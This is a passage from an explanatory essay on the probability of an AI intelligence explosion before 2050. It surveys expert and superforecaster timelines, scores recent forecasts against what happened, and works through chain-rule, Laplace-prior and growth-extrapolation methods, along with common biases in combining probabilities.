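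*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports 2025 interviews with 25 researchers, eleven of whom worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI gets very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. All but two were willing to discuss an explosion as the natural consequence, but they disagreed about when it would come and how fast it would be. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers, who see unreleased systems but also have money and careers invested in them. These 25 don't represent the field, since 157 other invitees didn't take part and ten of the 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations.

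### The newest expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI unusually precisely, as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much as a person. Panellists forecast whether, and when, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

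The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does, an even chance of happening by 2050. On this forecast, the overall chance is about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, and 50% by sometime in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100, with a median date of 2047 if it happens by then.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament gave a median 21% chance of AGI by 2050. The superforecasters' median has roughly doubled in four years, although the 2022 question used a different definition, which required Nick Bostrom to say that AGI existed.

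An intelligence explosion could start before the date this definition gives. A company might automate its research with a model it never sells, which wouldn't count under the definition. AI could also do all AI research while still failing at law or accounting.

The panel also forecast how important AI would be by 2040, a question closer to the consequences of an explosion. The scale had ten levels, with level 8 comparable to electricity, level 9 to agriculture and level 10 to the rise of humans. Experts gave level 10 an average chance of 11%, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. An explosion in the 2030s could stop short of level 10, or happen too late to have such effects by 2040, so these figures are more like a lower limit on the chance of an explosion than an estimate of it.

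### Individual forecasts in late 2026

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives the earliest of the prominent dates. In November 2026 he put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. He defines minimal AGI as AI that can do the kinds of thinking an ordinary person typically can, a much lower standard than the panel's. Since at least 2011, Legg has expected roughly human-level AI in the second half of the 2020s, based largely on the growth of computing, so he isn't just reacting to recent excitement.

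Demis Hassabis, who also co-founded DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* in the Free Press Journal (2026). He uses the term to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including scientific creativity. He proposes testing whether an AI that knows only what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity. A system could pass Legg's test years before it passed this one.

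In November, Patel forecast that AI would match the best AI researchers within a couple of years. He also expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind mainly because AI improved so quickly at mathematics.

Few people give a date for an intelligence explosion itself. In spring 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that if current trends simply continued, they would lead to something like AGI and an intelligence explosion in three to four years, and that an acceleration could shorten this to one or two. The 1,171 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) were less specific. They wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but that it's hard to predict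 how much this would speed up progress.

In a debate that Patel published in November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. Erdil had argued in an earlier essay for Epoch AI, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), that AI research needs experimental compute as well as labour, and that AI still lacks many abilities people take for granted. So even someone on the slow side of this debate considers an explosion within about two years a serious possibility and expects full automation a decade before 2050.

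Others expect no explosion. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology and safety-critical uses need long testing. Slow adoption would delay AI's effects on hospitals and banks, but would do much less to stop an AI company from using AI in its own research. Naam expects fast progress without a runaway loop, for reasons that apply directly to that research.

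In 2020, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the first general AI system was about fifty years away. By the beginning of 2025, the median had moved to the early 2030s. The forecast is partly about robots, since the system has to assemble a model car from instructions.

According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI systems equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But nobody yet knows how well this skill carries over to other kinds of question. People measured it by checking thousands of short-term forecasts, and they can't do the same for forecasts about 2050.

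### How recent forecasts did

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored forecasts from the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, 1,580 AI researchers answered the latest survey in the Grace series (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and a mathematician working with Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, that November. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a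 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave at most 30%. Todd had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
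| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts underestimated progress. They assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow about halfway back to the old trend, but it didn't. Todd also misjudged how test scores rise. When AI improves steadily, going from 2% to 4% on a hard test can take as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so low scores can become high ones very quickly.

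A separate group of forecasters was about right on benchmarks, though it too underestimated revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the group predicted AI would score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and it scored 40.7%. The group was also nearly right on a test of AI research tasks, but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking. It expected AI that beats humans at every cognitive task much sooner than most experts did, with a median date of 2030 according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

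*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to 75%. Stretching the scenario's timeline to match would make its intelligence explosion run from late 2027 to mid-2029 at 65%, or from about August 2027 to the end of 2028 at 75%. They expect it to come later than this calculation suggests, because companies can't keep adding chips and staff so quickly.

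Over a longer period, the record is more balanced. The 2016 survey asked researchers to date 32 specific milestones, and six years later Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts "just right" overall. Some company leaders' predictions have already proved too early. Late in 2024, Elon Musk said that AI would be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

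People are also too sure of their forecasts. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. For a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right, whatever happened, even though anyone could have guaranteed a correct range by answering 0 to 100. People were overconfident on every question.

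### How much the record should count

Benchmark and revenue forecasts are about how quickly AI improves while companies add chips and people do much of the research. An explosion also requires the feedback loop to be strong enough once AI takes over the research. The fact that forecasters underestimated AI's progress on FrontierMath is therefore good evidence that AI will be able to do AI research sooner than most experts thought, but weak evidence about how much diminishing returns or a shortage of experimental compute would weaken the feedback loop.

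An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that AI will do nearly all AI research by 2035, and thinks the past eighteen months of surprises were three times as likely if that is true as if it is false. Their estimate rises to 67%. Suppose they also give a 45% chance that the loop is strong enough for an explosion, and think the surprises were only 1.2 times as likely if it is as if it isn't. That estimate rises to just under 50%.

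The surprises also aren't independent. If AI improves faster than expected in general, it will beat forecasts on mathematics, programming and revenue together, so five misses may be little more evidence than one. Far fewer forecasts have been scored on work that is hard to check, such as choosing research directions, than on mathematics. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

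Todd suggests that anyone who had allowed six to eighteen months for company leaders' six-month predictions would have done well. If allowing one to three times as long also worked over longer periods, Hassabis's forecast of two to three years would become two to nine, putting human-level AI between 2028 and 2035. Nobody has tested the rule over periods that long. But even if the delay were twice as great, human-level AI would still arrive several years before 2050.

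### Extrapolating economic growth

Another way to forecast an explosion is to look at the history of the world economy instead of AI research. The economist Robin Hanson divides this history into eras. When people lived by hunting, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years. Farming shortened this to around 900 years, and industry to about 15. Another jump of similar size would shorten it to between three weeks and three months. Growth has sped up this much twice before, but two jumps are too few to predict when a third would come.

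David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In its simplest form, the model is:

growth rate of Y = a · Y^B

Y is world output, a is a constant, and B describes how much faster a larger economy grows. If B is above zero, growth keeps accelerating and output reaches infinity at a finite date, as in the fifth assumption's model of software. Roodman also included random shocks, so his model gives a range of dates, with a median of 2047.

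It would be a mistake to rely on the 2047 date, even though it is strikingly close to Kurzweil's and comes from a method that uses no information about AI. On a curve of this kind, the growth rate always equals 1 divided by the product of B and the number of years left until the curve reaches infinity. If B is 0.5 and that happens in 2047, twenty-one years from now, the world economy should already be growing at about 9.5% a year, but it is growing at about 3%. Starting from 3%, the same formula gives sixty-seven years, which moves the date to the early 2090s.

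For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The curve stopped fitting because, in the twentieth century, richer families began having fewer children, so extra output no longer led to proportionately more people. AI could restore the loop, because a richer economy can buy more chips and run more automated researchers on them. The extrapolation is therefore a reason to take very fast growth seriously if AI can replace human labour. But it can't be used to predict when that will happen, because its date comes from a period when more output led to more ideas by supporting more people.

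The method also relies on world output, which is the wrong measure of an intelligence explosion. AI could improve enormously inside data centres for a year or two before the effects showed up in world output, and the economy could boom without AI research speeding itself up.

### Estimating from seventy years of trying

Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what someone should believe who knew only how long people had tried to build human-level AI without success. The method is a version of Laplace's rule, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. Each attempt either works or fails, and every failure makes success on the next attempt look a little less likely. If the chance on the first attempt was 1/N and n attempts have failed, the chance of at least one success in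 the next m attempts is:

m / (N − 1 + n + m)

AI became a field in 1956, so by 2026 researchers had tried for seventy years. If each year counts as one attempt, n is 70 and m is 23. But AI research has grown a great deal, so a year in the 1960s probably shouldn't count as much as one in the 2020s. In the last column of the table, an attempt is instead a fixed amount of research, equal to the yearly average so far. If research grows by 7% a year, the next twenty-three years will contain about 264 such attempts.

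| Chance on the first attempt | Human-level AI before 2050, counting years | Human-level AI before 2050, counting research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 24% | 79% |
| 1 in 100 | 12% | 61% |
| 1 in 300 | 6% | 42% |

The top row uses Laplace's original rule. Its estimate is too high, because the rule implies that the handful of researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of success in their first year. The other rows are more reasonable but still range from 6% to 61%. Davidson's central estimate was an 8% chance by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18% depending on the assumptions.

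The answer depends mostly on what counts as an attempt, and the historical record doesn't show which definition is right. These figures are all for human-level AI, so the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2050 would be lower, unless AI can automate its own research before it matches humans at everything else.

The main weakness of Davidson's method is that it treats every year without human-level AI as an equal failure. It counts 2026, when AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the same as 1974, when funding was collapsing. The method is useful for someone who distrusts every argument about how AI works, and it still gives a chance of several percent or more that human-level AI arrives before 2050. What AI can now do justifies an estimate well above the figures that come from counting years.

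## How to combine the assumptions into one probability

All six assumptions can be likely while an explosion that needs all of them is unlikely. To find the chance that several things are all true, we multiply the chance of the first by the chance of the second if the first is true, then by the chance of the third if the first two are true, and so on:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

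The chain rule multiplies the probability of the first assumption by the probability of each later one, given that all the earlier ones are true. The result is always correct if those probabilities are. They have to be conditional because the assumptions may be related. Suppose A and B each have a 50% chance, but are either both true or both false. The chance of both is then 50%, while multiplying the two separate figures gives 25%.

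Modest differences in the probabilities of the steps change the product a lot. If each of five steps has a probability of 90%, the product is 59%. At 70% each, it falls to 17%, even though every step is still likely.

| Chance of each step | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

### The multiple-stage fallacy

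A sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into more steps and giving each a reasonable-sounding chance. Yudkowsky named this the "multiple-stage fallacy" in 2016. His example was an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, for a combined chance of about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but the prediction-market probability was 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

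Yudkowsky found three faults in arguments of this kind:

1. The probabilities aren't truly conditional. A candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than the one the forecaster had in mind at the start.
2. The list leaves out other routes to the same outcome.
3. People prefer middling probabilities, because 95% sounds overconfident, and enough middling numbers always multiply to almost nothing.

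The first fault is hard to avoid even for someone who knows about it, because people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they live through one. In 2026, for example, AI proved a famous conjecture decades before the median AI researcher expected it to. Anyone who had made such a proof one step in a chain should now count that step as done and also raise the probabilities of the later steps, because a proof this early means that AI research is going unusually well.

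Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks forecasters need to do more than tell themselves that their numbers are conditional. Harms was criticising a blogger who had multiplied the probabilities of five stages to get a 2.6% chance of an AI catastrophe. As a parody, Harms divides the next century into a hundred yearly steps. The seemingly modest assumption that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence each year gives a 63% chance of disaster within the century. Nobody has evidence about a specific year such as 2093, so the result depends almost entirely on the choice of 99% and the number of steps.

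Yudkowsky went too far in concluding that people shouldn't use the method at all. He had also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that frozen bodies could be revived. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had left out other routes because they seemed much less likely. A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. It's better to keep the chain short and to check it by also estimating several steps together as one.

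### Why a detailed story seems too likely

The opposite mistake is to think a story is likely because its parts fit together. In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year, and their average was higher, at 0.47%.

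The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. But an invasion would explain the suspension, which makes the story easier to believe. Scenarios such as *AI 2027* can mislead in the same way. An account of which company automates its research in which month makes an explosion easier to imagine, though every added detail makes that exact account less likely. A detailed story about how AI progress will stall has the same problem.

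An earlier paper by the same psychologists, *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), describes an experiment that shows both mistakes at once. People could choose between bets on drawing marbles from bags:

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Draw red once from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

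Most people preferred the first bet to the second and the second to the third, even though the third was the most likely to win and the first the least likely. They seem to start from the chance of a single draw and adjust too little for the number of draws. An explosion through one particular route is like the first bet, because every step has to work. An explosion through any route is more like the third, because only one route has to work. So people may overestimate the chance of the scenario they have in mind and underestimate the chance that at least one of the others happens.

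### A cautious and a confident reader

The next table applies the chain rule to an explosion driven by software alone. All the numbers are illustrative, and each is the chance that a step holds if all the steps above it hold. The fifth step requires the gains to last until progress is ten times as fast as before.

| Step | Cautious reader | Confident reader |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No collapse or halt pushes an explosion past 2050 | 85% | 95% |
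| 2. Human-level research ability is reachable in time and is no limit | 70% | 97% |
| 3. Hardware grows enough to get there | 85% | 97% |
| 4. Software improves enough to get there | 85% | 97% |
| 5. Gains outpace diminishing returns for long enough | 30% | 70% |
| 6. No other input holds research back | 35% | 75% |
| All six | 4.5% | 46% |

After four steps, the cautious reader has a 43% chance that AI takes over AI research in time, with no collapse or halt, and the confident reader has 87%. The cautious figure is close to the median expert's 40% for AGI by 2050, though that is a somewhat different milestone. So someone can agree with the typical expert about AI's abilities and still put the chance of an explosion below 5%, because the last two steps remove most of the remaining probability.

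The confident reader's probability is about ten times the cautious reader's, 46% compared with 4.5%. The last two steps, which concern the feedback loop, account for a factor of five. The second, third and fourth steps together account for a factor of 1.8, and the first, which concerns collapse and halts, for only 1.1. If the cautious reader adopted the confident reader's figures for the last two steps, the probability would rise to 23%. Adopting the confident figure for the first step would raise it only to 5%. The confident reader's probability would fall to 9% with the cautious figures for the last two steps, but only to 41% with the cautious figure for the first.

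These readers would therefore learn more from a good experiment on diminishing returns or experimental compute than from an argument about nuclear war. The 45% and 55% given earlier for the fifth and sixth assumptions lie between these readers' estimates.

The multiple-stage fallacy may make the cautious column's estimate too low. Steps two to four multiply to 51%. Suppose the cautious reader instead answered a single question, whether AI will be able to take over AI research in time if nothing stops its development, and said 65%. Splitting the question would then have lowered the estimate by 14 percentage points, probably because 85% felt suitably humble for hardware and software. Using 65% raises the final answer only from 4.5% to 5.8%, because the feedback loop step still has the largest effect on it.

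### If software alone fails

So far the calculation has covered one route. To add another, we need the chance that it succeeds in the cases where the first fails:

P(explosion) = P(software route works) + P(software route fails) × P(another route works, given that failure)

The hardware routes are the most likely alternatives. Davidson and colleagues put the odds at 50% for software alone, 75% with chip design and 90% for the whole chain, without setting a deadline. Each route includes the loops before it, so 90% is already the chance that at least one of them works. Treating the three as independent would raise that to almost 99%. Their figures imply that if software alone fails, adding chip design produces the acceleration about half the time.

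Better chip design can help if software research runs into diminishing returns or a shortage of compute, but it helps much less if AI never became good enough to do research, and not at all if a war has destroyed the data centres. In the worked example, the cautious reader has a 38% chance that the first four steps hold but the fifth or sixth fails, and the confident reader has 41%. If better hardware still led to an explosion before 2050 in a tenth of those cases for the cautious reader and a quarter for the confident one, their answers would rise to about 8% and 56%. Applying the one-tenth to every kind of failure would raise the cautious reader's answer to 14%, which is much too high.

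Including the extra route raises the confident reader's probability by more percentage points than the cautious reader's, but it nearly doubles the cautious reader's probability. Leaving out alternative routes is therefore a more serious mistake for someone who doubts the main one.

Brain emulation is a more independent alternative, because it could work even if machine learning stalled well below the human level. An emulated researcher could be copied, and on fast enough hardware could think faster than the original. But on Chalmers's timetable, emulation would arrive long after 2050. Without help from advanced AI, it probably adds less than one percentage point to the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2050.

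The sudden arrival of an automated workforce could also cause a short explosion, even if the fifth assumption is false. A reader who counts this possibility can include it in the fifth step or add it as a separate route, but doing both would count it twice.

### How the assumptions affect each other

Hardware and software progress are linked because researchers need chips to test ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as dependent on experimental compute. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The time horizon reached 27 hours in late 2026. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach a working year, roughly 2,000 hours, in just under two years. Halving that growth rate would lengthen the doubling time to 7.2 months, and reaching a working year would take nearly four years.

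The model assumes that software progress can't take off without more compute, so it isn't evidence against a software-driven explosion.

When two assumptions tend to hold or fail together, the chance that both hold is higher than the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose hardware has an 80% chance of growing enough, and software has a 90% chance of improving enough if hardware does but only a 50% chance if it doesn't. The chance that both happen is 80% times 90%, or 72%. Multiplying 80% by software's overall chance, which is 82%, would give only about 66%.

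Fast progress and deliberate halts are linked in the opposite way. Governments have little reason to stop AI that disappoints, but AI that is about to automate its own research could frighten them. Suppose AI has a 35% chance of getting that far if nobody interferes. If it is on course to do so, the chance of a halt is 25%, and if it isn't, the chance is 2%, which makes the overall chance of a halt 10%. The chance that AI gets there is then 35% × 75%, or 26%. Using the overall chance of a halt would give 35% × 90%, or 32%, which is too high. The steps can be multiplied in any order, but it's easier to put the halt last and estimate how likely governments would be to intervene if they saw an explosion coming.

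In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander gives a high estimate for a halt. He sees a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause before AI becomes too powerful for people to stop. The pause he describes is closer to slow, monitored progress than to a complete stop, but he thinks it could give people twenty to fifty more years. If every such pause came before an explosion and lasted past 2050, the confident reader's 46% would fall to about 27%. That is an extreme case, since some pauses would come too late and others would end early. Still, it shows that although collapse changes the answer little for almost any reader, the first step in the worked example has a small effect only if long halts are unlikely.

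Alexander also shows why an old estimate can't simply be multiplied by the probability of a new condition. He had put the chance of an AI disaster at 20% before he considered a pause realistic. Multiplying by the 60% chance of no pause would give 12%, but he stays at about 20%. This is partly because pauses are more likely in worlds where things were already going well, and partly because a pause may only postpone the danger. The second reason matters less for a forecast with a 2050 deadline, because an explosion postponed to 2055 doesn't count.

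### Chances that change over time

A single yes or no for each assumption doesn't show when it holds. A shortage of chips for experiments might prevent an explosion in 2030 but not in 2045. The assumptions also have to hold at the same time. Rapid hardware growth in the late 2020s is less useful if AI can't do research until the 2040s. Some steps get easier with time because there will be more chips, while others get harder because people may already have made the easiest software improvements.

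One way to include time is to estimate the chance of an explosion in each year, if none has happened yet. With yearly chances h₁, h₂ and so on up to h₂₃ for 2049, the chance of an explosion before 2050 is:

1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h₂₃)

The yearly chance could fall. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described AGI as "this decade or bust", by which he meant that the chance per year would be lower afterwards. He expected compute growth to slow after 2030, as the easy algorithmic gains ran out. He has since come to expect much faster progress, but that doesn't affect his argument that the yearly chance will fall if AGI hasn't arrived by the time compute growth slows.

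Alexander's forecasts, by contrast, imply that the yearly chance of AGI rises slightly after 2034. He defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, assuming no major catastrophe or international pause. These figures imply that the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, is about 5.6% from 2028 to 2034 and about 6.1% from 2035 to 2045. So he seems to expect new ideas and accumulated hardware to make up for slower growth in compute.

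The next table gives invented yearly chances for the same two readers, with all routes included.

| Period | Cautious reader, per year | Confident reader, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2032 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 2033–2040 | 0.4% | 3% |
| 2041–2049 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Before 2050 | 8% | 55% |

The totals are close to those from the chain, but the readers differ on when an explosion is most likely. The cautious reader's yearly chance rises over time because they think current AI is far from the threshold and hardware loops will need time. The confident reader's yearly chance falls because they think AI is already close and the best chance comes while compute is growing fast. If 2032 ends without an explosion, the confident reader's chance for the remaining years drops to 35%, while the cautious reader's is still about 7%.

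The confident reader's estimate should probably drop further. Suppose they had thought a yearly chance of 10% and one of 1% were equally likely. Six years without an explosion are much less likely at 10%, so the probability that 10% was right would fall from one half to about 36%. A chain with one fixed number per step can't easily include this kind of learning.

### When the inputs or the model may be wrong

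In Tadepalli's model, the best guesses alone hide how uncertain the result is. They imply an explosion, but only 49% of the simulations produce one. If the best guesses had fallen just below the threshold, they would have implied no explosion, even though many simulations would still have produced one.

The same thing happens with yearly chances. If the chance is 5.5% every year, the probability of an explosion before 2050 is 73%. Now suppose the yearly chance is either 1% or 10% and we can't tell which. The average yearly chance is still 5.5%, but the two cases give probabilities of 21% and 91%, which average 56%. We should therefore calculate the probability for each case first and then average the results.

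Uncertainty shared between steps can also raise a low combined probability. Suppose the fifth and sixth steps each have an average chance of 50%. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance of both. If the true chance is equally likely to be 20% for both steps or 80% for both, depending on how much automated researchers can learn from cheap experiments, the chance of both is either 4% or 64%, which averages to 34%.

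People usually make the ranges for their inputs too narrow. *Judgment under Uncertainty* reports that in most studies, about 30% of true values fell outside ranges that people were 98% sure contained them. A forecaster who tests a model only with inputs from such ranges has probably left out plausible values.

The model itself may also be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is really the probability of the outcome if the argument behind the calculation is sound. The theory could be false, the model could leave something out, or somebody could have made an arithmetical mistake. The full calculation is:

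P(explosion) = P(sound) × P(explosion if sound) + P(flawed) × P(explosion if flawed)

Suppose a sceptic's chain gives 1%, the argument has a 20% chance of being seriously flawed, and the sceptic would say 20% without it. The answer then rises to 4.8%. If the chain had given 0.1%, the answer would still be just over 4%, because nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. An enthusiast whose model gives 90% should make the same correction, which lowers the answer to 76% with the same two 20% figures.

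The correction pulls an estimate towards whatever the person would believe without the model, which isn't necessarily 50%. That belief might come from expert forecasts, the record of past predictions or a different model. If the sceptic's estimate without the model were 2% instead of 20%, allowing for a flawed argument would raise the answer only from 1% to 1.2%. So a very low estimate needs both a chain of doubtful steps and a reason to expect no explosion even if the chain is wrong.
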